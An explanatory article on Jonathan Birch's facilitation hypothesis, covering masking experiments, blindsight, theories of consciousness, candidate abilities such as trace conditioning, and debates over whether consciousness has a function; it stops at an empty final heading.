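# The facilitation hypothesis and cluster-based inference of consciousness

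## Conscious and unconscious perception, and the problem of subjects who cannot report

The facilitation hypothesis is the claim that perceiving something consciously makes a group of cognitive abilities possible, or easier, compared with perceiving the same thing unconsciously. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2020) named the hypothesis and proposed using it to look for consciousness in animals such as bees, which cannot report what they experience. If researchers find the whole group of abilities in such an animal, Birch argues, they have evidence that the animal is conscious. Other writers have asked whether the same reasoning works for AI systems. The hypothesis depends on a contrast between conscious and unconscious perception, and nearly everything known about that contrast comes from experiments on adult humans who can say what they saw.

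### Experience and access

The word "consciousness" has several meanings, and the philosopher Ned Block (1995) separated two of them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. One of these, phenomenal consciousness, is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste salt or have a toothache. Block admits that this definition is circular and thinks the best anyone can do is point to examples. The facilitation hypothesis is about consciousness in this sense, which is also what the word usually means in work on animal minds.

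Block's other notion is access consciousness, or cognitive access. A content is access-conscious when it is ready for use in reasoning, speech and the rational control of action. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

Two imagined cases illustrate the difference between experiencing something and having access to information about it. Suppose that a person has no visual experience of one part of the room, yet finds herself knowing that there is an X there, much as some people know the time without looking at a clock. She has access to the information but does not experience the X. Now suppose that a man deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some while. Block holds that the man experienced the noise all along but gained full access to it only at noon. A sceptic can answer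 that the man did not experience the noise until noon. It is hard to see how the man's own report could settle the matter, since anything he says draws on what he has access to.

In ordinary life, experience and access mostly occur together, so researchers test for signs of access and treat them as signs of experience. In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik compare this to inferring fire from smoke. They add that if people experience more than they can access, which is still disputed, such tests will miss some experience.

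Having the capacity for consciousness is different from being conscious at a given time, and both are different from being conscious of a particular stimulus. A person under deep anaesthesia has the capacity but is not conscious, while a driver who misses a road sign is conscious, but not of the sign. *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) uses "sentience" in a broad sense that refers to the capacity, so that an animal is sentient if, at least under the right conditions, such as being fully awake, there is something it is like to be that animal. Experiments on human perception take the capacity for granted and vary only whether a person is conscious of a given stimulus. Anyone who is conscious of a tone is conscious, and therefore has the capacity, but missing the tone does not imply that a person lacks either. Experiments with particular sounds and lights can therefore bear on whether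 a bee is sentient, but a bee's failure to notice one light is little evidence that it is not.

### Keeping a stimulus out of awareness

To compare conscious with unconscious perception, an experimenter needs the same stimulus to reach the brain in both conditions but awareness in only one. Mudrik and Deouell (2022), in *Neuroscientific Evidence for Processing Without Awareness*, review the available methods. The most common is backward masking, in which a second image, the mask, replaces a briefly flashed one so quickly that the viewer sees only the mask. *A Re-Exploration of our Unconscious* reports that 126 of the 187 studies in a set of meta-analyses used this method.

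Whether a mask hides a stimulus depends on the delay between the two. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and then surrounded its position with letters. When the letters came 33 milliseconds after the digit, people mostly reported seeing no digit; at 66 milliseconds they mostly saw it. Most ratings were either "not seen" or clearly seen, with few in between. At intervals of 50 and 66 milliseconds, participants judged better than chance whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, even on trials where they rated it as unseen. Psychologists call it unconscious perception when a stimulus affects what people do although they do not experience it.

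Other procedures exploit the limits of attention or show each eye a different image. In the attentional blink, images follow one another about every 100 milliseconds while the viewer watches for two targets. The viewer often misses the second target if it comes 200 to 600 milliseconds after the first. Continuous flash suppression shows a faint image to one eye and fast-changing, high-contrast patterns to the other, usually the dominant one, so that the viewer sees only the patterns. It can hide an image for several seconds, which gives slow unconscious processes more time to work than ordinary masking does. *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression* gives a figure of 10 to 40 milliseconds for ordinary masking. Continuous flash suppression has also produced perhaps the most inconsistent results of any method, according to *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial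 cueing*. Distraction alone can be enough, since people absorbed in a demanding task can fail to notice a shape in plain view. Birch uses "masking" for all of these methods, including distraction.

*Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people can register that two objects belong together, like a camera and a tripod, without seeing them. In each trial, a participant sits in a dim room and looks at a small cross for 400 milliseconds. Four scrambled pictures then flash by, 50 milliseconds each. Two objects appear for 33 milliseconds, one on each side of the centre, followed by a blank of 17 milliseconds and another scrambled picture. The whole sequence runs three times. Next, a new pair of objects fades in over two seconds, and the participant presses a key as soon as she can to say whether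 these two are related. She then rates how well she saw the hidden pair, from 1 ("I didn't see anything") to 4 ("I saw the pair clearly"). Last, she says whether the hidden objects were related, guessing if necessary.

The rating is a subjective measure of awareness, and the forced guess is an objective one. Many researchers call a stimulus unseen only if participants report seeing nothing and also guess at chance, though others dispute whether even this is enough. Palgi and colleagues analysed only the trials rated 1, about 80 per cent of the total, on which participants guessed correctly 50.9 per cent of the time. The hidden pair made no difference to speed. Participants took 1,415 milliseconds when the hidden and visible pairs matched (both related or both unrelated) and 1,414 when they did not.

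For another group, the experimenters lengthened the blank after the hidden pair to 200 milliseconds, which made the pair easy to see. These participants answered about 160 milliseconds faster when the pairs matched. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters also adjusted the contrast of the images for each person in the unseen version. Palgi and colleagues also worried that the slow fade-in might outlast a brief unconscious effect. They then recorded brain activity and again found no convincing sign that the brain had registered the relation between unseen objects.

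### Blindsight

Brain damage can have the same effect as masking, but for much longer. People who lose part of the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signal from the eyes, become blind in a matching part of the visual field. Some of them can still respond to things there. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) recalls how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz tested DB, a patient who was apparently blind in half of his visual field after surgery. DB protested that he saw nothing, but when Weiskrantz asked him to guess, he correctly guessed an object's position and shape. Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight. DB was as surprised as anyone, and did not regard the successful guesses as his own seeing.

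Patients with blindsight choose correctly among options that an experimenter offers them, but they do not volunteer that something is there or plan around it. Block stresses that they therefore lack access to the stimulus as well as experience of it, so we cannot tell from blindsight alone which loss accounts for what they are unable to do. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* endorses a dissenting view of blindsight itself, that the gap between performance and awareness comes from the way researchers question patients.

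The work that led to DB's case was on a monkey, Helen, who, unlike DB, could not be questioned. Weiskrantz had removed her primary visual cortex, and she seemed completely blind until Humphrey began to play with her and offer her treats. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. Humphrey suspected that she did not believe she could see, because her confidence vanished when she was frightened. Block points out that some of her visual cortex remained, and that she may simply have had some sight.

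A monkey cannot deny seeing something, so researchers now compare its performance on two tasks, as Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*. In the first, a target appears without warning and the animal responds only if it detects it. In the second, researchers press the animal to respond, much as Weiskrantz pressed DB to guess. With identical stimuli, the same animal can perform at about 50 per cent, or chance, in the first task and above 90 per cent in the second. This pattern closely matches human blindsight, but it is behavioural, and inferring what the monkey does or does not experience relies on the human patients who could describe their own case.

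### What the theories say, and why they depend on report

Scientists disagree about what makes the difference between a conscious and an unconscious state. Five proposals matter most for the facilitation hypothesis:

- Global workspace theory: a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech.
- Recurrent processing theory: a perception is conscious when signals loop back within the sensory areas of the brain instead of only passing forward through them.
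- Higher-order theories: a state is conscious when the mind also represents itself as being in that state.
- Integrated information theory: an experience is identical to a certain kind of causal structure, and a brain process is conscious when it falls within the region where the integration of information is at its maximum.
- The midbrain theory of the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker: mechanisms in the midbrain, an old region beneath the cortex, are enough for experience because they combine the senses into a model of the animal moving through its surroundings.

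Experiments that compare such theories usually begin by sorting trials according to what people report. Del Cul and colleagues found that activity across frontal, parietal and temporal areas, starting about 270 milliseconds after the digit appeared, tracked reports of seeing it. Earlier activity in the visual areas tracked those reports less closely. They took this as support for the global workspace over purely local loops, but acknowledged that a method without overt report might reveal conscious perception without the widespread activity.

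Merker supported the midbrain theory with evidence from children born with severe damage to the cortex. These children turned towards stimuli and, according to their carers, seemed to recognise their families. Critics reply that some cortex usually remains in these children. The children also cannot report whether they experienced anything when they responded.

As Birch notes, experimenters assume that healthy adults can accurately say what they experience, and they calibrate their masks against those reports. Without reports, they have nothing obvious to calibrate against. An experimenter can check that a 17-millisecond gap hides a picture by asking human subjects what they saw, but with a bee she needs another way to tell whether a flower was hidden or the bee saw it and ignored it.

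Infants, like animals, have no words, and they cannot follow instructions either. Researchers can instead look for a brain response to a break in a pattern of tones, a test that Negro and Mudrik say others have extended even to foetuses. Patients who are unresponsive after brain injury may understand speech but be unable to move. Doctors can ask such a patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their own house while in a scanner, and check whether the brain activity resembles that of healthy people doing the same. A positive result is persuasive because the patient has in effect answered a question.

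AI systems pose the opposite problem. A chatbot can describe feelings at any length, but it learned to write from human text full of such descriptions and could produce them whether or not it felt anything. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed training a system on data that contains no discussion of the nature of consciousness, then seeing whether it speculates about the subject unprompted. Negro and Mudrik list this test as hypothetical.

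Researchers have looked for substitutes for speech. Eye movements and pupil size can track what people see without their saying so. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* describes mice that learned to run to a central target when they detected nothing on either side. Browning and Birch caution that a substitute valid in humans may not track experience in another species.

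### Markers

Judging these hard cases requires something to observe, whether one relies on a full theory, no theory, or a minimal assumption that many theories share. A marker of consciousness is an observable feature whose presence raises the probability that a system is conscious without guaranteeing it. If C stands for "the system is conscious" and M for "the system shows the feature", then M is a marker when P(C | M) > P(C). A sufficient condition is stronger, because every system that meets it is conscious.

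Birch compares markers to the symptoms of a disease. A cough is evidence of pneumonia, though many people cough without having it, and a doctor has stronger evidence when more of the typical symptoms occur together. Learned avoidance is an example of a marker that is far from sufficient on its own. People often learn to avoid things because of how those things felt, but experimenters have also found learned avoidance in rat spinal cords cut off from the brain and in a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons. Birch thinks it would be credulous to infer experience from the avoidance alone, though he does not claim that the cord and the worm have no experience.

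The probability in the definition describes the observer's uncertainty. In Negro and Mudrik's example, a test that leaves a 0.6 chance that a system is conscious does not mean the system is six-tenths conscious. They also warn against concluding much from a failed test. A dreaming person, for example, may not follow any commands but is still conscious.

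## The facilitation hypothesis and the argument built on it

Birch proposed the facilitation hypothesis to break a deadlock over how to investigate animal consciousness. Some researchers, including the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein, hold that insects have experiences. Their opponents regard insects as "natural zombies", animals that do clever things without experiencing anything. These opponents often argue that engineers could build a robot to do the same things, and nobody would think the robot was conscious. Bees have about a million neurons and humans about a hundred billion, and their brains are laid out very differently, so comparing anatomy does little to settle the question. Similar disputes exist about octopuses, crabs and fish, and in each the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence as well as about whether the animal is conscious.

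Birch thinks both of the usual ways of answering such questions fail. One starts from a complete theory of consciousness, and the other tries to do without any theory.

### Starting from a theory

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended that researchers first devise a theory of human consciousness and then see which of its features apply to which animals. Birch calls this the theory-heavy approach and applies it to global workspace theory. Even if that theory is correct for every adult who can report their experiences, it could be read cautiously, as a theory of only those adults that implies nothing about bees, or more ambitiously, as implying that anything with a global workspace is conscious.

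The philosopher Peter Carruthers pointed out that the ambitious reading leaves open how much of the human network an animal must have. A person who loses the power of speech still has most of it, but it is less clear what to say if she also loses the ability to work out what other people are thinking. If any broadcasting network were enough, some very simple robots would be conscious. Yet there is no reason to require the full human network, which includes language and a grasp of social norms. To draw the line somewhere in between, researchers would first have to know which animals and brain-damaged patients are conscious, and they had hoped to use the theory to find that out.

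Merker's midbrain theory requires much less. Barron and Klein applied it to insects by pointing to the central complex, a brain region that combines information from several senses into a model of the moving animal, much as part of the midbrain does in vertebrates. They argue that if the midbrain is enough for experience in humans, the central complex should be enough in bees.

The weak point here is the human evidence. The children Merker relied on cannot report what they experience, and people with blindsight, who can, deny seeing anything in the blind area although their midbrains are intact. Barron and Klein also cite a brain-imaging study of people waking from anaesthesia, in which midbrain structures played an important part, but parts of the cortex were also involved. The experimenters treated opening the eyes on command as a sign of consciousness, although unconscious people sometimes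 respond to simple commands too.

Birch calls this the dilemma of demandingness. A demanding condition, such as having the whole human workspace, is well supported because the people who meet it can describe their experience, but no other animal meets it. The more a theorist relaxes the condition to include animals such as bees, the weaker the evidence that meeting it is enough for consciousness, because that evidence has to come from subjects who cannot describe their experience.

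### Starting without a theory

The theory-neutral approach is to collect similarities between humans and animals and argue from those. Birch's main example is the philosopher Michael Tye, who relies on a rule he traces to Newton, that the same effects have the same causes. Suppose humans and crabs respond to a harmful stimulus in the same way, and that in humans the feeling of pain causes the response. Tye holds that we may infer that pain causes it in crabs too, unless we have a "defeater", a reason to think that something incompatible with that explanation is going on in the crab.

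Without the exception for defeaters, the rule would lead us to attribute pain to the severed rat spinal cords that learn to avoid a stimulus, and to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that backs away from acid and swims off in another direction. Browning and Birch take the paramecium example from the philosopher Matthias Michel. Most people would say that a paramecium's lack of a nervous system defeats the inference to pain. But then a sceptic about insect pain can ask why insects' lack of a cortex does not defeat the inference for them too.

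Tye answers that children born with hardly any cortex appear to be conscious. Merker relies on the same evidence, and anyone who finds it convincing could adopt the midbrain theory directly. The evidence also doesn't settle the case of insects, whose brains lack the whole division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. To set that difference aside, Tye needs some account of which differences between brains matter. In one respect this account would have to be more ambitious than global workspace theory, because it would have to cover what is necessary for consciousness, not only what is sufficient. Birch concludes that some theory is unavoidable and looks for the most minimal one that will suffice.

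### The hypothesis, clause by clause

His theory-light approach rests on one assumption, the facilitation hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that conscious perception of a stimulus, compared with unconscious perception, facilitates a cluster of cognitive abilities in relation to that stimulus.

The hypothesis compares two ways in which a subject can perceive the same thing, with everything else held fixed, including the stimulus and the difficulty of the task. For example, one might compare what a person can learn about a tone when she hears it consciously with what she can learn when it affects her unconsciously. Birch offers the hypothesis as a general truth about conscious perception under the actual laws of nature, although the evidence for it comes from humans. Because the hypothesis does not compare conscious creatures with creatures that have no experience, a robot that learned everything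 a person can learn and felt nothing would not be a counterexample. Such a robot would be a problem for anyone who inferred consciousness directly from the abilities, and the later steps of Birch's argument are meant to address that problem.

"Facilitates" is deliberately weaker than "is necessary for". Birch takes the idea from Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith, who developed it in response to growing evidence of what people can do with stimuli they do not consciously see. Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, explain that it is no longer certain whether any mental process needs consciousness. Perhaps each can happen in some form without consciousness but works better with it. An experiment in which people do a task unconsciously therefore does not refute the hypothesis, provided they are slower or less reliable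 than when they consciously perceive the stimulus. But if an ability can occur without consciousness, finding it in a bee is weaker evidence that the bee is conscious than it would be if the ability required consciousness.

The abilities also have to concern the stimulus itself. Hearing a tone consciously should help someone learn what follows the tone, but the hypothesis does not predict that it will help her learn about a light she has not noticed. Several abilities also have to appear and disappear together, because a critic can easily dismiss a single ability as one that happens to involve consciousness in humans but need not do so elsewhere.

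Birch argues that all the currently popular theories can accept this much. A global workspace theorist holds that broadcasting a content makes it available to other systems. Someone who places consciousness earlier, in sensory processing, can hold that conscious perception gives those systems richer information. An integrated information theorist can say the same of processing inside the region of maximum integration. These theorists would probably disagree about which abilities belong to the cluster.

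The hypothesis excludes two views. The first is cognitive epiphenomenalism about perception, the view that people could do everything they do with consciously perceived stimuli just as quickly and reliably with unconsciously perceived ones. Birch replies that we can report only what we perceive consciously, and that this is hard to explain unless the experience has some effect on the report. The second view is that conscious perception makes only report possible. Conscious perception could still be valuable, since people who can tell each other what they see make better decisions together. But there would be no cluster of abilities, and nothing for researchers to look for in an animal without language. Birch answers this view empirically, by citing three other abilities that conscious perception seems to facilitate.

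### Three candidate abilities

Trace conditioning is the best known. In eyeblink experiments, a sound comes shortly before a puff of air to the eye, and after enough pairings people start to blink at the sound. In the delay version, the sound is still playing when the puff arrives. In the trace version, the sound stops and a short silence follows, so the learner must somehow link the puff to a sound that has already ended. Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, tested both versions on healthy volunteers and amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The silence lasted half a second to a second. Afterwards they assessed whether each person had worked out how the sounds and puffs were related in time. Volunteers who had not worked this out failed to learn the trace version, but awareness of the relation made no difference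 in the delay version. The patients learned the delay version at a normal rate and failed the trace version. The groups were very small. Clark's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* lists seven aware volunteers, seven unaware volunteers and four patients for the trace version, and only three unaware volunteers for the delay version.

Other laboratories have confirmed the result for trace conditioning but dispute the one for delay conditioning. Knuttinen, Power and colleagues (2001), in *Awareness in Classical Differential Eyeblink Conditioning in Young and Aging Humans*, had 134 people watch a silent Chaplin film while one sound preceded puffs of air and another never did. People counted as aware if they correctly answered at least 13 of 17 questions about how the sounds and puffs were related. With a half-second gap between sound and puff, aware participants eventually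 blinked at the predictive sound about 40 percentage points more often than at the other one, while the difference for unaware participants never exceeded 10 points. Awareness also mattered in the delay version, which only aware participants learned. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011) reports the same pattern from two experiments that followed Clark and Squire's procedure.

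One possible explanation is that people who understand the relation blink on purpose. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* describes this problem as unsolved. Squire's group tried to exclude such blinks by counting only those in the last half-second before the puff. But Lovibond, in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, used the same window with 166 students and found that awareness was related to learning in both versions. By contrast, *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* reports a delay experiment in which students who had to tell a tone from white noise learned equally well whether or not they were aware. Birch points out that the claim about trace conditioning holds whichever side is right about delay. But he also uses delay conditioning as an example of a simpler ability that should remain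 when a stimulus is masked. If delay conditioning needs awareness too, researchers will have to find a different comparison.

The second candidate is rapid reversal learning, in which someone learns that one thing predicts another and then quickly adjusts when the experimenter switches the relation. Travers and colleagues showed people an arrow pointing left or right just before a target appeared on one side of a screen, and asked them to press the button on the target's side as fast as they could. The arrow pointed to the correct side 75 per cent of the time in one block of 100 trials and only 25 per cent in another, but nobody told the participants when the blocks changed. Each of the 26 people in the analysis did this with arrows that stayed on screen for 400 milliseconds and with arrows that a mask covered after 33. When asked which way the arrows had pointed, they were right about 98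 per cent of the 400-millisecond arrows and 50 per cent of the masked ones, which is chance. Both kinds of arrow sped up responses on the side they pointed to. When the arrows became misleading, this effect disappeared for the visible ones but stayed about the same for the masked ones. In a second experiment, which measured eye movements, people again adjusted to changes in the arrows' reliability only if they could see them. People may still be able to learn unconsciously more slowly, over thousands of trials.

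Cross-modal learning, the third candidate, means learning to associate things perceived through different senses, such as a smell and a sound. Much of the evidence concerns the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes which syllable the listener hears. Palmer and Ramsey (2012), in *The function of consciousness in multisensory integration*, used continuous flash suppression to hide moving lips while people listened to speech, and the McGurk effect vanished. In other experiments they hid two pairs of moving lips, only one of which matched the speech, and then showed a target where one of the pairs had been. How well people recognised the target depended on whether the lips there had matched, so consciously heard speech could still influence how people processed unseen lips. Palmer and Ramsey inferred that information can pass from one sense to another only if the person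 is conscious of it in the sense it comes from. Scott, Samaha, Chrisley and Dienes challenged this in 2018 with results suggesting that people can learn to associate a sound and a sight when conscious of neither. Birch doubts that the team kept the sounds out of awareness. They excluded participants who reported hearing the spoken name, but someone could have consciously heard a noise without recognising it as a name. He considers the question open, and *Auditory–visual integration during nonconscious perception* notes that few studies have tested whether two unconscious stimuli from different senses can combine.

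In the conditioning studies, the "unaware" participants could hear the sounds but had not worked out which one came before the puff. Travers and colleagues call this implicit learning, and distinguish it from learning about a stimulus that one does not consciously perceive. The facilitation hypothesis is about stimuli that are not consciously perceived, so even a flawless replication of Clark and Squire would support it only indirectly.

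It is also unclear whether awareness of the relation helps people learn it. Knuttinen and colleagues acknowledge that awareness may be a by-product of successful learning, and a questionnaire given at the end cannot show which came first. In follow-up work, Clark and Squire told some participants about the relation beforehand, and this improved trace conditioning. But when they told people about the relation and then gave them a distracting task, trace conditioning was still impaired.

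That fits a rival explanation. *Fishnition* (Droege, Schwob and Weiss, 2021) suggests that people absorbed in the film blocked out the sounds and puffs, and so neither learned the relation nor became aware of it. The paper also cites evidence of trace conditioning with a masked sound and in patients in a vegetative state. If those findings hold up, consciousness at most makes trace conditioning easier, which is enough for the facilitation hypothesis but less than Clark and Squire claimed.

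The arrow experiment comes closer, because the arrows were the same and only their visibility was meant to change. But the visible arrows stayed on screen twelve times as long, so the signal participants could learn from was stronger as well as conscious. The McGurk experiments did hide the stimulus, but they tested whether people combine lips and sounds they have associated all their lives, not whether they can learn a new association.

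### From the abilities to consciousness

With a cluster established in humans, Birch would look for it in another species. His inference can be set out in five premises:

1. In humans, conscious perception of a stimulus makes certain abilities possible or easier in relation to it, compared with unconscious perception.
2. These abilities form a cluster: they come and go together, depending on whether the person perceives the stimulus consciously.
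3. The target animal has a substantial part of the cluster.
4. Masking a stimulus switches those abilities off together in the animal and leaves simpler ones intact, as it does in humans.
5. The best explanation of this match is that the animal, like us, consciously perceives the stimulus when nothing masks it.

The conclusion is that the animal is probably conscious. Since the argument is an inference to the best explanation, someone could accept the first four premises and reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves.

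Psychologists who think that unconscious perception can do nearly everything conscious perception can may dispute premise 1. Others doubt the experiments, either because they think participants saw more than they admitted or because the conscious trials also had stronger stimuli. A philosophical objection is that experience and cognitive access come and go together in these experiments, as in blindsight, so access alone might produce the facilitation.

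There is little evidence for premise 2 so far. The three candidate abilities have been tested in separate experiments, with different participants and different ways of preventing awareness. Such experiments can show that each ability depends on awareness, but not that the three vary together.

Objections to premise 3 are usually about exactly what the animal can do. Clark and Squire's participants had to learn how long after the sound the puff would come, and time their blinks to match. An animal might associate two events across a gap without learning how long the gap is, and nobody has linked that simpler ability to consciousness in humans. Birch therefore asks for trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning "of the right kind", and accepts that researchers don't yet know exactly what the right kind is.

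Birch uses Premise 4 to answer critics who accept that an animal has all three abilities but can imagine it using them without experience. One objection to the premise is that no one can tell whether a mask has worked on an animal that cannot report. He replies that if one procedure switches off the whole cluster but spares simpler abilities, this supports both the claim that the abilities involve consciousness and the claim that the procedure really masks the stimulus. No one had tried this on bees when he wrote, and he did not think the evidence yet showed that bees are conscious.

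The robot argument is an objection to premise 5. If a machine could have the cluster without experience, so could a bee, and something other than consciousness might explain why the bee's abilities occur together. Attention is one possibility, given what Droege and colleagues propose about the film. Another objection to this premise is that consciousness looks like the best explanation only to someone who already accepts global workspace theory.

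More radical critics hold that nothing about cognition could be evidence of experience. Birch does not think animal researchers owe these critics an answer, because their objection applies equally to the scientific study of consciousness in humans. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects all such evidence, but not to a critic who accepts it for humans, where it can be checked against reports, and doubts only that it applies to bees.

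### Symptoms and sufficient conditions

The comparison with symptoms explains how Birch hopes to escape the dilemma of demandingness, which arises for anyone who looks for a condition that guarantees consciousness. A doctor without a blood test can still diagnose a disease from its symptoms, even though they don't guarantee it. Similarly, Birch claims that the case for consciousness grows stronger as researchers find more of the cluster, not that part or all of the cluster is sufficient for consciousness. The case would be weak for an animal with only one or two of the abilities, and he accepts that it may never be stronger for invertebrates.

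Shea and the philosopher Tim Bayne had already used a similar analogy for unresponsive patients. They assume that consciousness is a natural kind, a real category like a chemical element or a disease, whose signs cluster because they share an underlying nature. Birch also assumes that conscious perception facilitates cognition, which narrows down the signs to look for. Learned avoidance, for instance, would count only if human experiments showed that conscious perception facilitates it. Birch, unlike Tye, can therefore decline to infer experience from the behaviour of a rat's spinal cord without first working out what would defeat the inference.

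The analogy breaks down because doctors learned which symptoms go with pneumonia by checking many patients by other means, such as X-rays. For consciousness, the nearest equivalent is verbal report, which only humans can give. We are therefore extrapolating from one species if we assume that the same signs mean the same thing in a bee. Birch's masking test is a way of checking that assumption using the animal's own behaviour.

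Birch treats the abilities as evidence of consciousness, not as its definition, so he can also leave open what consciousness is and what it needs from a brain. He expects the brain structures that support it to vary greatly between species. If researchers found the cluster in many animals and traced it in all of them to a simpler kind of global broadcasting, they would have some reason to think that the simpler kind is enough for consciousness, at least in living things. They would then have a principled way to decide which parts of the human workspace an animal can lack and still be conscious, which the theory-heavy approach lacked at the start.

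## Whether consciousness does anything for cognition

The first premise of Birch's argument is about facilitation, which Birch describes as a causal relation. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether experience causes anything at all. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- A conscious state causes the ability. When someone consciously hears a tone, her perception of it helps her learn what follows.
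- The state causes the ability because it is conscious. If the experience were missing and everything else stayed the same, she would learn less well.
- One underlying mechanism produces both. Something in her brain gives rise to the experience and, by a separate route, to the learning.

### What the experiments can separate

A conscious state might cause a behaviour because it is conscious or because of its other properties. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, points out that proving that the state causes the behaviour does not show which explanation is correct.

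Suppose, for example, that a brickmaker's raw clay is grey and contains iron, so that firing makes it both hard and red. If someone builds one wall from the red bricks and another from unfired grey ones, only the red wall will survive a wet winter. It survives because its bricks are hard enough to keep out the rain, not because they are red. The builder could check this by building a third wall from raw clay dyed red.

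The arrow experiment by Travers and colleagues supports the claim that consciously perceiving the arrows helped people adjust when the arrows became misleading. But the visible arrows also stayed on screen longer and probably caused activity across more of the brain, as stimuli that people report seeing tend to do. Either difference might explain the adjustment. A better experiment could show both kinds of arrow for the same length of time, but it could not remove every difference. If experience depends on the brain, any difference in experience must come with a physical difference in the brain, and nobody knows how to change the experience alone.

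Whether experiments can show that consciousness helps learning depends on what consciousness is. If being conscious is being broadcast to many systems in the brain, then a perception that helps learning because it is broadcast also helps because it is conscious. If experience is something further that accompanies the broadcast, the same experiments give no reason to think that it contributes anything. Birch's examples of what to hold fixed are the stimulus and the difficulty of the task, not the rest of the brain process. On that reading, experiments can test his first premise without settling whether the experience itself is what helps.

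### The case against a function

Humphrey quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's complaint that consciousness "seems to be among the chronically unemployed", because our minds could apparently do everything just as well without it. *Consciousness matters* (Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, 2022) distinguishes two views the complaint might express. Conscious inessentialism is the view that any intelligent activity we carry out with consciousness could also be carried out without it. Epiphenomenalism is the view that consciousness exists but plays no functional role. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, just as electric cars show that driving doesn't require petrol, even though petrol still powers the cars that run on it.

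*Functions of Consciousness* (Seth, 2008) quotes the best-known statement of epiphenomenalism, by the biologist Thomas Huxley. He compared animal consciousness to a steam locomotive's whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, 2015) sets out a common argument for the view. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, apart from rare coincidences such as two bullets from a firing squad striking at once. So if experience is not physical, it has no physical effects, and pain never makes anyone cry out.

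A parallel argument challenges the view that experience is physical but distinct from the fundamental physical properties beneath it. This argument may prove too much, since remembering and being broadcast are also higher-level properties, and few scientists would conclude that memory does nothing. Robinson and colleagues find epiphenomenalism unappealing, partly because it is unclear how we could know about a property that has no effects.

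Huxley's view differs from the "cognitive epiphenomenalism" that Birch's hypothesis excludes. Experiments can refute cognitive epiphenomenalism by showing that people do better with stimuli they perceive consciously. A follower of Huxley can accept every experimental result in Birch's favour and attribute the better performance to the brain process that underlies the experience, rather than to the experience itself.

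In *Consciousness and its function* (2008), Rosenthal takes a more modest position, distinguishing what a mental state does from what its being conscious adds. A thought about a favourite food can make someone want to eat, and Rosenthal thinks the thought's content explains this whether or not the thought is conscious. He cites experiments in which people made better complex consumer choices when they had not deliberated consciously. Shepherd and Bayne call that finding controversial in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*.

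Rosenthal accepts that people do sums more efficiently when they think consciously, but he attributes both the efficiency and the consciousness to putting the steps into words. This makes people more efficient because they learn the rules of arithmetic by applying them in words. It also makes the thoughts conscious because, on his theory, people are always conscious of the thoughts they express in speech.

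Rosenthal's argument does not directly challenge the facilitation hypothesis, because he restricts it to thoughts, desires and intentions and expressly leaves perception aside. Weiskrantz proposed, much as Birch does, that people can think flexibly about what they perceive only if they perceive it consciously. Rosenthal calls this proposal important but does not try to answer it. He also allows that consciousness has some effects, but argues that for thoughts and desires they are too small and varied to be of much benefit. His explanation of arithmetic could still be adapted to perception, with broadcasting or attention in place of putting thoughts into words.

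Robinson and colleagues explore the possibility that consciousness evolved without being useful. Natural selection acts on what an organism does, so it would not favour an animal that has experiences over one that behaves identically without them. Complex brains may have evolved because they were useful, with consciousness as a by-product. The blind spot in the eye is also a by-product, which exists because the fibres of the optic nerve have to leave through the retina somewhere. Alternatively, consciousness may have arisen by accident and spread by chance, as they suppose eye colour did.

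By-products can have effects. The pinkish-grey colour of the cortex, for example, affects how it reflects light, though this doesn't help the organism. Huxley's whistle arguably illustrates this view better than his own, since a whistle can frighten cattle even if it does nothing for the engine. Gottlieb observes that if consciousness is a by-product with little biological use, it would be surprising if it also facilitated several kinds of cognition. This is still possible, however. Robinson and colleagues give reading as an example of something that did not evolve for its own sake but may well have a function now. The facilitation hypothesis concerns what conscious perception does, so it could be true even if natural selection never favoured consciousness for doing it.

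The main evidence for the by-product view is that nobody has found a function for consciousness that researchers agree on. Robinson and colleagues consider one piece of evidence against it, from complex partial seizures. A person having one may go on driving or playing the piano, apparently without consciousness, but seems unable to make important decisions or form new plans. This might mean that planning needs consciousness, or that the seizure disrupts the two separately or disrupts something else both depend on.

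Integrated information theory suggests another way for experience to lack a special function. It holds that an experience is identical to a certain causal structure, and so has causal power. But this does not settle what the structure does for behaviour, and Shepherd and Bayne conclude that the theory leaves the function of consciousness open. The theory also implies that two systems could respond identically to every input while only one was conscious, because a network with the right feedback loops and a network with none can produce the same responses.

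### Access without experience

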